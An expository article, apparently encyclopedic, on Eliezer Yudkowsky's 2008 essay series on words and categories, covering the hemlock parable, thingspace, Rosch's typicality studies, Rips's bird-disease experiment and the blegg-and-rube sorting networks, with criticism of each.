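# Early Rationalist Essays on Words, Categories and Clusters, and Their Later Use in AI Alignment

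## What the 2008 essays are and the view of definitions they opposed

*A Human's Guide to Words* is a series of 28 short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, on how words work in human thinking and how they mislead it. The essays appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias between 1 February and 6 March 2008, while Yudkowsky was working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main thesis is that a definition can be wrong. He accepts that words are conventions and that nothing in the sound "tiger" ties it to tigers. But he rejects the conclusion many people draw from this, that they may define a word any way they like and never be mistaken.

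Overcoming Bias started in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and put his old posts on it, which readers could follow in order as "sequences". The essays on words are one of these sequences and are also part of MIRI's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), an ebook of around 340 of his posts.

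The series runs roughly from stories to mathematics. It opens with two parables about the limits of logic. Yudkowsky then turns to psychology, explaining why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, and why it helps to picture things as points in an imagined space he calls thingspace. A long middle section covers arguments over words, such as whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. In four essays near the end, he draws on probability and information theory, the mathematics of codes and uncertainty, to ask which words are worth having. The last essay, "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong", lists mistakes and refers the reader to the essay that explains each one, so it also serves as a guide to the series.

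### The classical view of definitions

A concept is something in a mind. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. Someone who has the concept of a dog can recognise dogs, remember things about them and wonder whether a particular dog bites. A category is a grouping of things, such as all dogs. The word "dog" is a label for the concept, and a French speaker uses a different label for much the same concept.

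Traditionally, a thing belongs to a category if it meets the category's definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the classical theory as the view that every complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. In the standard example, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is male, adult and unmarried. *Classical Theory of Concepts*, an entry in Hal Pashler's *Encyclopedia of the Mind*, describes the theory in psychological terms, as the view that people who have an ordinary concept know its definition. The entry presents all the rival theories as reactions to this one in some way.

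The classical view appeals partly because it offers certainty. Anyone who knows that Tom is a bachelor knows without asking him that he is unmarried. In Yudkowsky's second parable, people try to get the same certainty about poison.

### The parable of hemlock

In *The Parable of Hemlock*, Socrates drinks a cup of hemlock in front of a small crowd. An onlooker wonders whether it will be enough to kill so good a man. A student of philosophy says it will, because all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and a mortal who drinks hemlock dies. The onlooker asks what would happen if Socrates were not mortal. The student finds the question absurd, because mortality is part of what "man" means, which makes the conclusion logically certain. They wait, but Socrates does not fall over, and the onlooker remarks that he does not seem to be mortal. The student replies that Socrates must then not be a man,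 and that this too is logically certain.

The problem is that the student never has to admit an error. Suppose "human" means "mortal featherless biped". Anyone who applies this definition strictly must check three things before calling Socrates human. His two legs and lack of feathers are easy to see, but nobody can observe that he is mortal until he dies. Neither his fluent Greek nor a DNA test would settle the question, since neither is logically equivalent to mortality. Nobody can therefore establish that Socrates is human until it is too late to use that fact to predict that he is mortal.

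Yudkowsky returned to the point eleven days later in *Empty Labels* (2008), where he replaced the word "human" with its definition. The old syllogism then reads: all [mortal, featherless, two-legged] things are mortal; Socrates is a [mortal, featherless, two-legged] thing; therefore Socrates is mortal. The conclusion only repeats part of the second premise. He also made up the word "zawa" for objects with the properties A, C and D. Someone who calls an object zawa seems to have discovered something about it, but has only restated that it has those three properties.

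No definition can decide what hemlock does to Socrates, and Yudkowsky's argument for this rests on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. (The probability that the pavement is wet, given that it has just rained, is much higher than the probability that it is wet on any odd day.) On the Bayesian account of evidence, which he adopts, an observation E supports a hypothesis H if E is more probable when H is true than when H is false:

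P(E | H) > P(E | not H)

Let H be "hemlock will kill Socrates" and let E be the fact that the student's syllogism is valid. A valid syllogism is valid in every possible world, including one where human biochemistry differs slightly and hemlock is harmless. The probability of E is therefore 1 whether or not H is true, so E is not evidence for or against H. Redefining "human" changes which sentences follow from which, but doesn't affect whether hemlock will kill Socrates.

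Yudkowsky offers a humbler way to reason. Things that wear clothes, talk and use tools have so far also breathed air and bled red blood. The last thirty of them to drink hemlock soon stopped moving. Socrates wears clothes and talks, and he has just drunk hemlock, so he will probably collapse within a few minutes, though this guess could be wrong. People can still use logic to work out what their guesses jointly imply, but logic cannot supply the guesses.

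*The Parable of the Dagger*, the first essay in the series, makes a related point with a puzzle adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan. A king shows his captive jester two boxes, one holding the key to his chains and the other a dagger. The jester deduces from the inscriptions on the lids that the key must be in the second box. He opens it and finds the dagger, because the king had simply written some words on the boxes and then put the dagger in the second one.

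### How far the parable reaches

A reader objected in the comments on *The Parable of Hemlock* that finding a valid argument from premises one already believes is some evidence for its conclusion, provided that one's beliefs have any connection with reality. That is correct, but it does not save the student's argument, because the support comes from the premises, and the student has made his main premise impossible to test by observation.

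A more damaging complaint was that Yudkowsky misrepresented Aristotle, whom he blamed for the error in several of these essays. Commenters replied that Aristotle probably defined the human being as a rational animal, with no mention of mortality. They added that he devoted most of his *Posterior Analytics* to how definitions can be discovered, which would be odd if he thought them arbitrary. Yudkowsky answered under *Empty Labels* that his target was "an Aristotelian notion but not necessarily Aristotle's notion", and that he knew Aristotle only from secondary sources because he could not stand the style. The essays are therefore unreliable as history. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) describes later, broader criticism that LessWrong had "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy, and offered bounties for clear precedents for ideas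 that Yudkowsky had presented as his own. Yudkowsky had, however, told a reader in 2008 that the point of the hemlock essay was not original and that he was re-explaining it for a wide audience.

The philosophically interesting objection came from a later reader, Lewis Powell, who doubted that "mortal" belongs in the definition. Without it, the syllogism is that all featherless bipeds are mortal, Socrates is a featherless biped, and therefore Socrates is mortal. This argument is no longer empty, but it is no longer certain either, because its first premise is a generalisation from experience, which one immortal featherless biped would refute. If the student puts mortality into the definition, he cannot tell who is human, and if he leaves it out, he has to guess like everyone else whether Socrates is mortal.

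A defender of the classical view can accept all of this. The parable refutes attempts to prove facts "by definition", but it leaves open whether ordinary concepts have definitions made of necessary and sufficient conditions. Arguing that they don't requires evidence about how people sort things, and Yudkowsky takes up that argument in the essays that follow.

### Why a definition is not free

Yudkowsky argues that definitions can do harm and that people cannot choose them at will, even if definitions prove nothing about the world. His argument depends on an old distinction between a word's intension, the rule or description that decides what it applies to, and its extension, the set of things it applies to. In *Sequence Exercise*, a set of practice answers on LessWrong, the intension of "politician" is roughly a person whose standing depends on representing some constituency in public office,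 and the extension includes Cicero, Jefferson and Metternich. Metternich, an unelected Austrian chancellor, fits that description rather badly, so the extension can fail to match the intension even in a textbook exercise.

People explain a word by using other words or by pointing to examples. Someone asked what "red" means can say that it is a colour and that a colour is a property of a thing, but each such answer leads only to more words. They can also point to a stop sign, some blood and a red shirt. In *Extensions and Intensions*, Yudkowsky argues that neither method conveys the concept itself. Someone who sees a finger pointing at one tiger may think the word means "dangerous animal", and someone who hears "dangerous, with yellow and black stripes" may think of giant hornets. The real intension of his own "tiger" concept, he writes, is a pattern of neurons that checks what he sees, and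 this is far too large to put into words. People give each other directions instead. His example is a passage by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who defined lithium with a long recipe of grinding, dissolving and electrolysing that would leave the reader with a piece of it.

So a speaker can't freely choose both a word's intension and its extension. If a speaker defines Mars as a large red rocky sphere with about a tenth of the Earth's mass, astronomers have to find out whether anything in the sky matches. If the speaker instead points to a red light at night and says "that is Mars", it is still an open question whether the light is a planet or the god of war. Someone who fixes both has made a claim about the world, which can be false. Yudkowsky thinks that in practice people keep thinking of the red light however they define "Mars", so they treat the freedom to define a word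 as a freedom to believe anything at all about a fixed set of objects.

*Words as Hidden Inferences* gives a second reason. In its example, you reach through a hole into a sealed barrel and draw out 11 blue eggs and 8 red cubes. Then you feel another egg. Only 58 per cent of the objects so far were blue, but all the eggs were, so you guess blue, and if you are careful you remember that you are guessing from a small sample. Once the blue eggs have a name, "bleggs", you are likely to think "a blegg" the next time you feel an egg shape, and to assume it is blue without noticing that you are making the same inference.

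That is why Yudkowsky denies that a new word is only an abbreviation. He claims that it also prompts the listener's brain to set up a category and expect its members to be alike. Here he supports this psychological claim only with examples, such as a man who would be eaten if he reasoned carefully from stripes to danger. He discusses the experiments later in the series.

When Yudkowsky calls a definition wrong, he means that people who rely on it will expect the wrong things or misunderstand each other, not that it is false in the way that a statement is. One commenter held that definitions can only be inconsistent, never incorrect. Yudkowsky foresaw this complaint and began his closing list by predicting that some reader would prefer the title "37 Ways That You Can Use Words Unwisely". Some entries on the list describe bad arguments, such as reaching for a dictionary in a moral dispute.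 Others describe failures of communication, such as departing from common usage for no reason. A smaller number concern the boundary itself, as when someone puts dolphins on a list of fish and insists that a list cannot be mistaken, and only these bear directly on the thesis. Yudkowsky compares the person who says that words are arbitrary to a driver speeding over thin ice who sees nothing special about any one angle of the steering wheel and so turns it at random.

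### The origin in AI design

Yudkowsky's interest in concepts predated the blog and came from trying to work out how to build a mind. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a long paper for a collection on artificial general intelligence, he divided a thinking system into five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In this account, a mind abstracts concepts from sensory input and combines them into thoughts.

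In this paper, Yudkowsky treats the classical view as an engineering mistake. He called it inadequate to the "messy, overlapping category structure of reality", and cited the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and the linguist George Lakoff on effects it cannot explain, such as people finding some members of a category more typical than others. He blamed the failures of older AI programs on a similarly thin view of concepts. These programs stored a concept as a bare token in the programming language LISP and linked it to other tokens. If someone gave all the tokens random new names, he argued, nobody could work out whether G0025 had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". A human concept holds much more, enough for people to picture a triangular light bulb within about a second of being asked. Yudkowsky pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges, apparently because sharp glass cuts. The 2008 series reuses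 the light bulb example and repeats the warning against treating words as LISP symbols.

The paper also contains an early sketch of his proposed alternative to definitions. An AI plays a game in which it must find the objects that open a lock, and the ones that work happen to be red. Their colours lie close together compared with those of all the available objects, so the AI can store "red" as a central point and a measure of spread. It needs no list of conditions, and the resulting concept has a best example and a blurred edge. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a system that looks for clusters in one feature at a time cannot detect that two features go together when neither is clustered alone. But the useful fact about the barrel of eggs and cubes is such a link, between shape and colour, and the clusters in the 2008 essays involve many features at once.

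## Categories as clusters, and category labels as inferences

### Thingspace

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture every object as a point in an imaginary space called thingspace, which has one dimension for each attribute, such as mass or volume. A robin's mass, say 70 grams, is one of its coordinates. Others give its size, shape, breast colour and the order of the bases in its DNA, which alone takes up millions of dimensions. Someone who knew the robin's exact position in a space with enough dimensions would know everything about the robin.

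Things are easier to compare as points in a space than as verbal descriptions. Most people would say that blue is closer to blue-green than to red, but could not say how much closer. If they write each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, with blue as (0, 0, 5), blue-green as (0, 3, 2) and red as (5, 0, 0), the straight-line distance from blue is about 4.2 units to blue-green and 7.1 to red. Points also make patterns easier to see. Heavier robins tend to be bigger, so on a graph of mass against volume they lie roughly along a line. Someone who is unsure of a robin's mass can picture a cloud instead of a point, densest where the robin most probably is.

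Yudkowsky then places all the world's birds in this space. Robins form a tight cluster, with sparrows, canaries and pigeons in clusters close by. Eagles and falcons lie a little further off, and penguins, chickens and ostriches further still. He compares the result to a cluster of galaxies with a few outliers. He pictures the human concept "bird" as a glow that is bright at the robins and sparrows, dim at the penguins and ostriches, and absent at Abraham Lincoln, who is very far away. The points are the extension of "bird" and the glow is its intension. In Yudkowsky's account, birds already resembled one another before people formed the concept by observing them.

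A group of very similar things may have no property that every member has and every outsider lacks. People deal with the exceptions by adding an adjective. Fred has nine fingers, so he would not be human if the definition required ten, but everyone calls him a nine-fingered human. Few defenders of the classical view would put ten fingers in the definition, so Fred is a weak counterexample. "Mother" is a better one. The central kind of mother conceives a child, gives birth to it and brings it up, while genetic, surrogate and adoptive mothers each do only part of this. Yudkowsky therefore accepts "feathered flying things" as a definition of birds. Penguins don't fly, but listeners can still identify the right cluster from the definition, and Yudkowsky regards further objections as nitpicking.

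Critics have argued that philosophers had already developed cluster concepts by the mid-twentieth century, and that Yudkowsky's new word "thingspace" mainly cut his readers off from that work.

### Whether density needs a distance

Yudkowsky later advised readers to draw category boundaries around unusually dense regions of thingspace. In the comments on *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008), a reader named Will asked how he was measuring distance. Density is an amount per unit of volume, and measuring volume requires first choosing how to measure distance.

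Yudkowsky replied that thingspace may not need a distance measure, since some methods of sorting draw boundaries without one. For methods that do need one, he mentioned "sphering", a statistical trick that rescales the space until the points are equally spread out in every direction, though he admitted this was ad hoc. Will answered that rescaling leaves open the main question of how to measure distance. In a straight line, (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is, at a distance of about 1.7 rather than 3. If one instead adds up the differences along each axis, both points are at a distance of 3. Straight-line distance is the obvious choice for positions in a room, but much less obvious when the numbers stand for an animal's energy use, its weight and its copies of a gene for green eyes.

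Yudkowsky's own definition of density addresses part of the objection. It compares how often attributes occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose half the animals on an island have feathers and half have beaks. If the two traits were unrelated, a quarter of the animals would have both. If almost half have both, the combination is more common than chance would predict, and we can find this out without measuring any distances. But somebody still has to choose the attributes, and the comparison doesn't show that a robin is closer to a sparrow than to a penguin.

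Yudkowsky places the birds so that the distances between them match, as closely as possible, how similar they look to people. This makes his picture partly circular, because human categories will naturally form clusters in a space built from human judgements of similarity. Showing that the clusters existed before the concept would require finding them without those judgements.

### Measuring typicality

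Psychologists had measured such judgements in the 1970s. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked students how well things fitted their idea of a category. She listed 50 to 60 items for each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, furniture and weapons. The students rated every item from 1, for a very good example, to 7, for a very poor one or something outside the category. She explained that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which dog someone would rather own.

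Rosch's analysis covered 209 students, whose ratings agreed closely. When she split the students into two random halves and compared their average ratings, the correlations were all 0.97 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Students from the west and east coasts of the United States also agreed, with correlations of at least 0.92. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the best example the top score. However, Rosch included only categories whose members people can draw, and left out abstract ones such as "number".

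In a second study, Rosch and Mervis (1975) connected these ratings to the features of the things being rated. The most typical members of a category shared the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of other categories. One would expect this from the thingspace picture, in which typical birds lie near the middle of the bird cluster and far from the mammals. The idea draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that games have no single feature in common but resemble one another as members of a family do.

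The edges of categories are less stable than their centres. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked people whether various items belonged to a category, then asked again in a later session. People disagreed with one another about intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often contradicted their own earlier answers.

### A disease among birds

Yudkowsky drew on this research in *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity* (2008) to look for a bias that typicality might cause. His main example came from *Inductive judgments about natural categories* (Rips, 1975), which reported three experiments with a total of 404 undergraduates. Rips told the students that one species on an island had an unknown disease and asked what proportion of another species would have it. Their estimates were higher for ducks when robins had the disease than for robins when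 ducks had it.

Rips had also built a small thingspace. He asked one group how similar pairs of birds were, with the word "bird" included as an item, and used their answers to place the items on a two-dimensional map. He then tested which distances on the map predicted a second group's estimates about the disease. People gave higher estimates when the two species were close together and when the infected species was close to "bird". How typical the other species was made no significant difference. The distance from robins to ducks is the same in both directions, so the whole asymmetry comes from robins being more typical birds.

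Yudkowsky considers this a mistake. Whatever makes ducks unlike robins also makes robins unlike ducks, so it should hinder the disease equally in both directions. The rules of probability support him, with one condition. Let R mean that robins have the disease and D that ducks have it:

P(D | R) = P(R and D) / P(R)

P(R | D) = P(R and D) / P(D)

Both fractions have the same numerator, so the answers can differ only if one species is more likely than the other to have the disease in the first place.

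The students may have had such a reason. A reader of *Seq Rerun Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, pictured a robin on a branch over a pond, fouling the water where a duck was feeding. Rips suggested that people who know nothing about how a disease is distributed assume it follows the same pattern as properties they know better. Robins share many properties with other birds, so people would expect other birds to share their diseases too. The asymmetry was also hard to reproduce. When Daniel Osherson and colleagues asked people in 1990 whether it is safer to argue from mice to bats or from bats to mice, the answers were evenly divided. They found a reliable difference only after telling people that there always was one, however small.

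The other part of Rips's result matters more for Yudkowsky's argument. The questions were about robins and ducks and didn't mention birds in general, yet the students' answers depended on how typical a bird the infected species was. The students were using the category "bird" to guess, though nobody had asked them to.

### Rival accounts of concepts

Rosch's findings suggested that people store a prototype of each category, an average or ideal member, and compare new things with it. An early experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, described in Medin and Rips's review *Concepts and Categories* (2005), seemed to confirm this. Posner and Keele taught people to sort distorted versions of random dot patterns. People could later sort the original patterns, which they had never seen. After a week they had become worse at sorting the versions they had studied, but their performance on the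 originals had held up better.

Other psychologists proposed that people store only the examples they have met. On this exemplar view, someone recognises a heron as a bird because it resembles the storks and flamingos they remember, without comparing it to an average bird. The two theories usually make the same predictions, so in 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer designed categories for which the predictions differ. They found that close similarity to a particular remembered example mattered more than the number of typical features. People also know that small birds are more likely to sing than large ones, which a single average bird cannot represent. According to Medin and Rips, exemplar models did better in early comparisons, and researchers later combined them with rules and, more controversially, with prototypes.

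Thingspace is compatible with either theory of categories. The glow around a new point might depend on its distance from the centre of a cluster, as in prototype theory, or from all the remembered points nearby, as in exemplar theory. Yudkowsky's picture of the birds, with many small clusters around the main one, suits exemplar theory rather well.

A deeper challenge came from Gregory Murphy and Medin, who argued in 1985 that people's theories about the world hold their concepts together. On this view, people have beliefs about why certain features go together, as well as noticing that they do. Medin and Rips give an example from psychiatry. The American manual DSM-IV defines mental disorders by lists of symptoms and takes no position on their causes, but clinicians still give more weight to symptoms that they believe cause the others. Medin and Rips also suggest that the usual explanation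 of categories may be backwards, and that the members of a group may seem similar because people have learned to put them together. People learning to tell two groups apart pay attention to the features that separate them, and may even learn to see new features. Adding causes to thingspace as further dimensions would still not explain why people care more about some dimensions than others.

The third difficulty is that typicality effects also occur in categories with exact definitions, as Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported in 1983 for categories of numbers. *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models*, a textbook chapter by Evans and Green (2006), gives the example that people rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 as better examples of even numbers than 98 or 10,002, though they presumably knew that every whole number is either odd or even. Yudkowsky had concluded from typicality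 effects that the classical view is a poor model of human psychology and that a thing can belong to a category to a greater or lesser degree. Neither conclusion follows from typicality effects, since 10,002 is a less typical even number than 2 but is just as even.

In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) accepts this criticism, although he has worked on prototypes for most of his career. He points out that there are also typical and untypical British citizens. Birds, Yudkowsky's favourite category, are an especially poor example, because biologists can define them as a distinct group with several features that all birds share.

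People's attempts to define words provide better evidence against the classical view. In the 1970s, Hampton interviewed people at length about eight categories. He could find features that every member had to have in only four of the categories, and people could not tell him which features these were. People also reason about categories in ways that strict definitions would rule out. They agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture.

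Psychologists now accept that typicality affects how quickly people sort things, what they remember and what they infer, and that many everyday categories have vague edges. They have not settled on one theory of how the mind stores concepts, and Hampton thinks it unreasonable to expect one structure for all of them. He contrasts everyday concepts such as fruit or furniture with the crime of receiving stolen goods, which he encountered as a juror in London. The judge told the jury to convict only if the accused had the property, somebody had previously stolen it, and the accused knew it was stolen. These conditions work as a classical definition. People also switch between kinds of concept. Hampton found that they rate a whale higher for typicality as a fish than for membership in the category, because they rely on biologists to decide what is a fish and on their own eyes to judge what looks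 like one. Yudkowsky's account is a reasonable description of many ordinary words, but not of all concepts.

### How sure to be about the next egg

If categories are clusters, then anyone who recognises a member from a few features is guessing at its other features. In *Words as Hidden Inferences*, you have drawn 11 blue eggs from a barrel when you feel another egg inside. Yudkowsky doesn't calculate the probability that this egg is blue, but you can with a simple model.

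Let p be the proportion of eggs that are blue. Suppose that before drawing any, you thought every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. For a given p, the chance of drawing 11 blue eggs in a row is p¹¹, and the chance of drawing 12 in a row is p¹². Averaged over all the values of p, these come to 1/12 and 1/13. Therefore:

P(next egg is blue | first 11 were blue) = (1/13) / (1/12) = 12/13

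The probability that the next egg will be blue is about 92 per cent. The probability that the next n eggs will all be blue is 12/(12 + n), which falls to one half when n is 12. These numbers depend on the prior as well as on the eggs, so someone who expected all the eggs in a barrel to look alike could reasonably be more confident from the start.

The label "blegg" hides the one-in-thirteen chance that the next egg is not blue, and the much greater doubt about whether all bleggs are blue. Yudkowsky adds that labels can block an inference, because people who have different words for two groups may stop expecting the groups to be alike. Rips's study supports the general idea that people infer things from categories, but because the students in it reasoned about familiar animals, it doesn't test whether inventing a word is enough to make them do so.

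### Bleggs and rubes

In *Disguised Queries* (2008), Yudkowsky moves the eggs and cubes to a factory, where you have just started work sorting objects from a conveyor belt. Susan, the senior sorter, tells you that blue egg-shaped objects are bleggs and go in one bin, while red cubes are rubes and go in the other. You soon notice that bleggs are also furry, slightly flexible and opaque, and that rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent.

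Then a purple egg arrives. It isn't blue, so it is not a blegg by the definition you were given. But it is furry, flexible and opaque, and you thought of it as an oddly coloured blegg before you remembered the definition. Susan agrees and tells you to put it in the blegg bin. You ask her what to do with an object whose features are more mixed, such as an orange, furry, translucent sphere with green tentacles. She has never seen one, but supposes she would take it to the sorting scanner. When you ask what the scanner detects, she says it shows which bin to use.

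Eventually Susan mentions that the bleggs contain vanadium ore and the rubes contain palladium, two metals that industry can use. She adds that only about 98 per cent of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2 per cent contain palladium. The share with vanadium is 95 per cent for purple bleggs and 92 per cent for hard ones. These exceptions complicate the apparent definition of a blegg as an object that contains vanadium, with colour, shape and fur only clues to what is inside.

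If you scan an otherwise ordinary blue, furry egg and find palladium, it should go in the rube bin, because the factory sorts objects for their metal, and you might as well call it a rube. But nearly all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, nearly all rubes do not, and blue eggs containing palladium are about as likely to glow as other blue eggs. So if someone asks whether this object will glow, you should guess as you would for a blegg. As far as you know, the same goes for any other feature you haven't checked.

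In this case, the sensible answer to "Is it a blegg?" depends on why someone is asking. The foreman may want to know which bin to use, while someone about to turn off the lights may want to know whether the object will glow. Yudkowsky calls such a question a disguised query because it stands in for another question that the asker needs answered. He argues that without that other question, nobody would have a reason to care whether the object was a blegg.

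He applies this to the argument over whether atheism is a religion. He thinks people who call atheism a religion usually mean that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism is just as likely to lead to violence. Those are claims about atheists, and a dictionary cannot settle them. As he puts it, "The points in thingspace don't move around when we redraw a boundary." Hampton's jury is an exception. It does need to look up the definition, because whether the defendant goes to prison depends on whether his conduct meets the legal definition.

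### Two networks

In *Neural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what kind of mind would sort objects this way, and compares two simple networks of linked nodes. For simplicity, he keeps only five features: colour, shape, texture, whether the object glows, and what metal it contains. Each feature has a node, with a positive value for the blegg version and a negative value for the rube version.

In Network 1, every feature links directly to every other, so five features need 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links. The network learns by a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the link between two nodes whenever both are active. After it has processed many bleggs, the links between blue, furry and egg-shaped are strong. When the input is a furry, reddish-purple egg, with the colour node set to −2/3 and the glow and metal nodes left blank, signals pass back and forth along the links until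 the values stop changing. The network then predicts that the object will glow and contains vanadium, although it has no node for "blegg".

This design has practical faults. The values may settle slowly or never, which would be a serious problem for an animal trying to recognise a tiger. The network can also count the same evidence twice, because raising the estimated probability that an object glows raises the estimated probability that it contains vanadium, which in turn raises the first estimate again. The number of links also grows quickly as features are added, and a hundred features would need 4,950 links.

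Network 2 adds a central node for the category and links each feature only to that node, so five features need five links and a hundred features need a hundred. Signals travel from the known features to the central node and then to the unknown features, so the network produces its answer in one pass.

Network 2 gains this speed by ignoring direct connections between features. Suppose red objects never glow, even when they are furry, egg-shaped and full of vanadium. Network 1 can represent this easily with a strong negative link between red and glowing. In Network 2, colour can affect the prediction about glowing only by making the object seem more or less like a blegg. Like naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, Network 2 assumes that once you know the category, knowing one feature doesn't help you predict another.

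Both networks add up the evidence from different features, so neither can learn certain combinations without extra nodes. Yudkowsky imagines that sea-blue objects usually contain vanadium, and so do spheres, but that sea-blue spheres always contain palladium. Since each feature alone is evidence of vanadium, the two together count as even stronger evidence of it in either network.

Yudkowsky uses the two networks to illustrate how a category might work in a mind, and states that neither is biologically realistic. But he guesses that the brain is closer to Network 2, because evolution favours designs that are fast and use few resources. As support, he suggests that you would probably not notice if the sea-blue objects never glowed, unless someone put twenty of them together and turned off the light.

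The psychological evidence is less favourable to this guess. Medin and colleagues found in 1982 that people notice when features go together within a category, and other researchers found the same for natural categories such as birds, where small ones tend to sing. A Network 2 with one node for all birds could not represent this. Medin and Rips describe later network models that solve the problem by giving each cluster within a category its own node, such as one for large birds and another for small ones. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that someone who saw the twenty sea-blue objects together would form a new subcategory. A mind might therefore use central nodes, but it would need more than one for each word.

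### The question that is left over

The next essay in the series uses the two networks to explain why people often feel that a question remains after they have learned everything about an object. Suppose you have examined one of the odd objects completely. It is blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque, it glows in the dark, and it contains palladium. You know which bin it belongs in. Many people would still want to ask whether it is really a blegg.

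You have now fixed the value of every node in Network 1 and of the five outer nodes in Network 2, but the middle node in Network 2 can still vary. Yudkowsky suggests that a mind built like Network 2 would experience this as an unanswered question. People feel that they are wondering about the object and don't notice that they are wondering about a part of their own minds, just as someone looking at a green cup thinks that the cup is green, not about the picture in their visual cortex.

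Yudkowsky gives the same explanation for the argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and for the dispute about Pluto. Astronomers knew where Pluto was, where it was going, and its shape and mass, but people still argued about whether it was a planet. A mind like Network 1 would say there was nothing left to ask. Yudkowsky thinks that even someone who says "it depends on how you define 'planet'" is thinking like Network 2, because they are still discussing what should set off the central node.

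One reader objected that people could still ask whether Pluto had cleared other objects from the region around its orbit. That factual question became important in the debate, but its answer would have been one more feature, and someone who knew it could still have wondered whether Pluto was a planet. The International Astronomical Union ended the official argument in 2006 by voting on a definition.

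Yudkowsky's explanation of the feeling is a plausible guess, and he offers no experiment to support it. Another possible explanation is that people believe each natural kind has a hidden inner cause that makes its members what they are, an idea Medin and Rips discuss. Someone who believes this about bleggs may keep asking whether an object is really a blegg because they think it contains something they have not yet seen. For living things they would often be right, since two animals can look alike and have very different DNA. The question becomes empty only once there is nothing more to find out about the object, and people arguing about a word may not know whether they have reached that point.

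## Arguments about words and ways to resolve them

### The falling tree

Yudkowsky's *Disputing Definitions* (2008) traces how people come to fight over a word. In a dialogue he invented, Albert and Barry argue about the old puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. Albert thinks it does, because every tree he has listened to made a sound as it fell, and he doesn't believe the world changes when he looks away. Barry asks how it can be a sound if nobody hears it.

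Albert then describes the roots snapping and the trunk hitting the ground, which sends vibrations through the air. Barry replies that without ears or nervous systems, nobody hears anything. Each man thinks he is supporting his own side, but neither has denied anything the other said about the forest. They insult each other, and then neither can back down without losing face. Each declares that he is right "by definition". They look in Merriam-Webster, where Albert finds pressure waves under definition 2c and Barry finds the sensation of hearing under 2b.

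Yudkowsky then rewrites the story so that he arrives in a time machine just before the argument starts and asks the two men whether "sound" should mean the vibrations, the experience of hearing them, or both. Albert says that any definition will do if people use it consistently, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. Yudkowsky proposes that they call the vibrations an "alberzle" and the experience a "bargulum". When the puzzle comes up again, Barry says that the tree makes an alberzle but not a bargulum, and asks for the next question.

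The same words can express a real disagreement between other people. One reader of the essays remembered discussing the tree with a woman who turned out to be a solipsist and believed that if nobody was there to hear it, there were no sound waves either. She and Albert would have disagreed about what happened in the forest, so replacing "sound" with two new words would not have resolved their argument.

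### Looking up the answer

In *Feel the Meaning* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that Albert and Barry turn to a dictionary because people experience a word's meaning as a property of the word, much as they experience redness as a property of an apple. He extends his model of a mind with a central node for each category by connecting the word to the node, so that hearing the word activates the node directly. Someone who hears "Tiger!" has no time for a slower process. If Susan points at a blue egg and says "blegg", you wonder what "blegg" means, not which category Susan associates with that noise. Albert likewise feels that "sound" simply means vibrations, so to him Barry seems to be denying a plain fact.

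Yudkowsky gives no experimental evidence for this, but it would explain why both men expect a reference book to settle the matter. He argues in *The Argument from Common Usage* (2008) that it can't, because dictionary editors record how people use words. If everyone thought the red light in the sky was the god of war, the dictionary would define "Mars" that way. He makes an exception for the dictionary of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, whose members need exact agreement on technical terms and vote on them.

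Ordinary speakers also benefit from using the same word for the same thing because it helps them understand each other, but Albert and Barry already do. Yudkowsky points out that if they were stranded on a desert island with no common language and had reached this understanding by drawing in the sand, they would have finished communicating.

Dictionaries are more useful than he allows. A commenter on *Disguised Queries* gave the example of someone who says most atheists believe in the divinity of Christ. This person is probably using "atheist" in an unusual sense, and could find that out from a dictionary. They would learn which people others call atheists, but not whether those people are honest or violent.

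### Wiggins, atheists and criminals

In *Sneaking in Connotations* (2008), Danny sees a man with green eyes and black hair walk into a restaurant. He calls the man a wiggin and says that wiggins commit all sorts of crimes. His sister Erda objects that Danny hasn't seen this man commit any. Danny opens the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which in this story defines a wiggin as a person with green eyes and black hair. He concludes that the man is a wiggin and tells Erda to watch him reach for the ketchup.

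The definition does prove that the man is a wiggin. But because it mentions only his eyes and hair, the word gives Danny no further evidence about crime:

P(criminal | wiggin) = P(criminal | green eyes and black hair)

To estimate either side of this equation, Danny would need to find out how often green-eyed, black-haired people commit crimes. Yudkowsky suggests that nobody would feel they had won an argument by drawing only the conclusion the dictionary supports, which is that the man is a wiggin and therefore has black hair.

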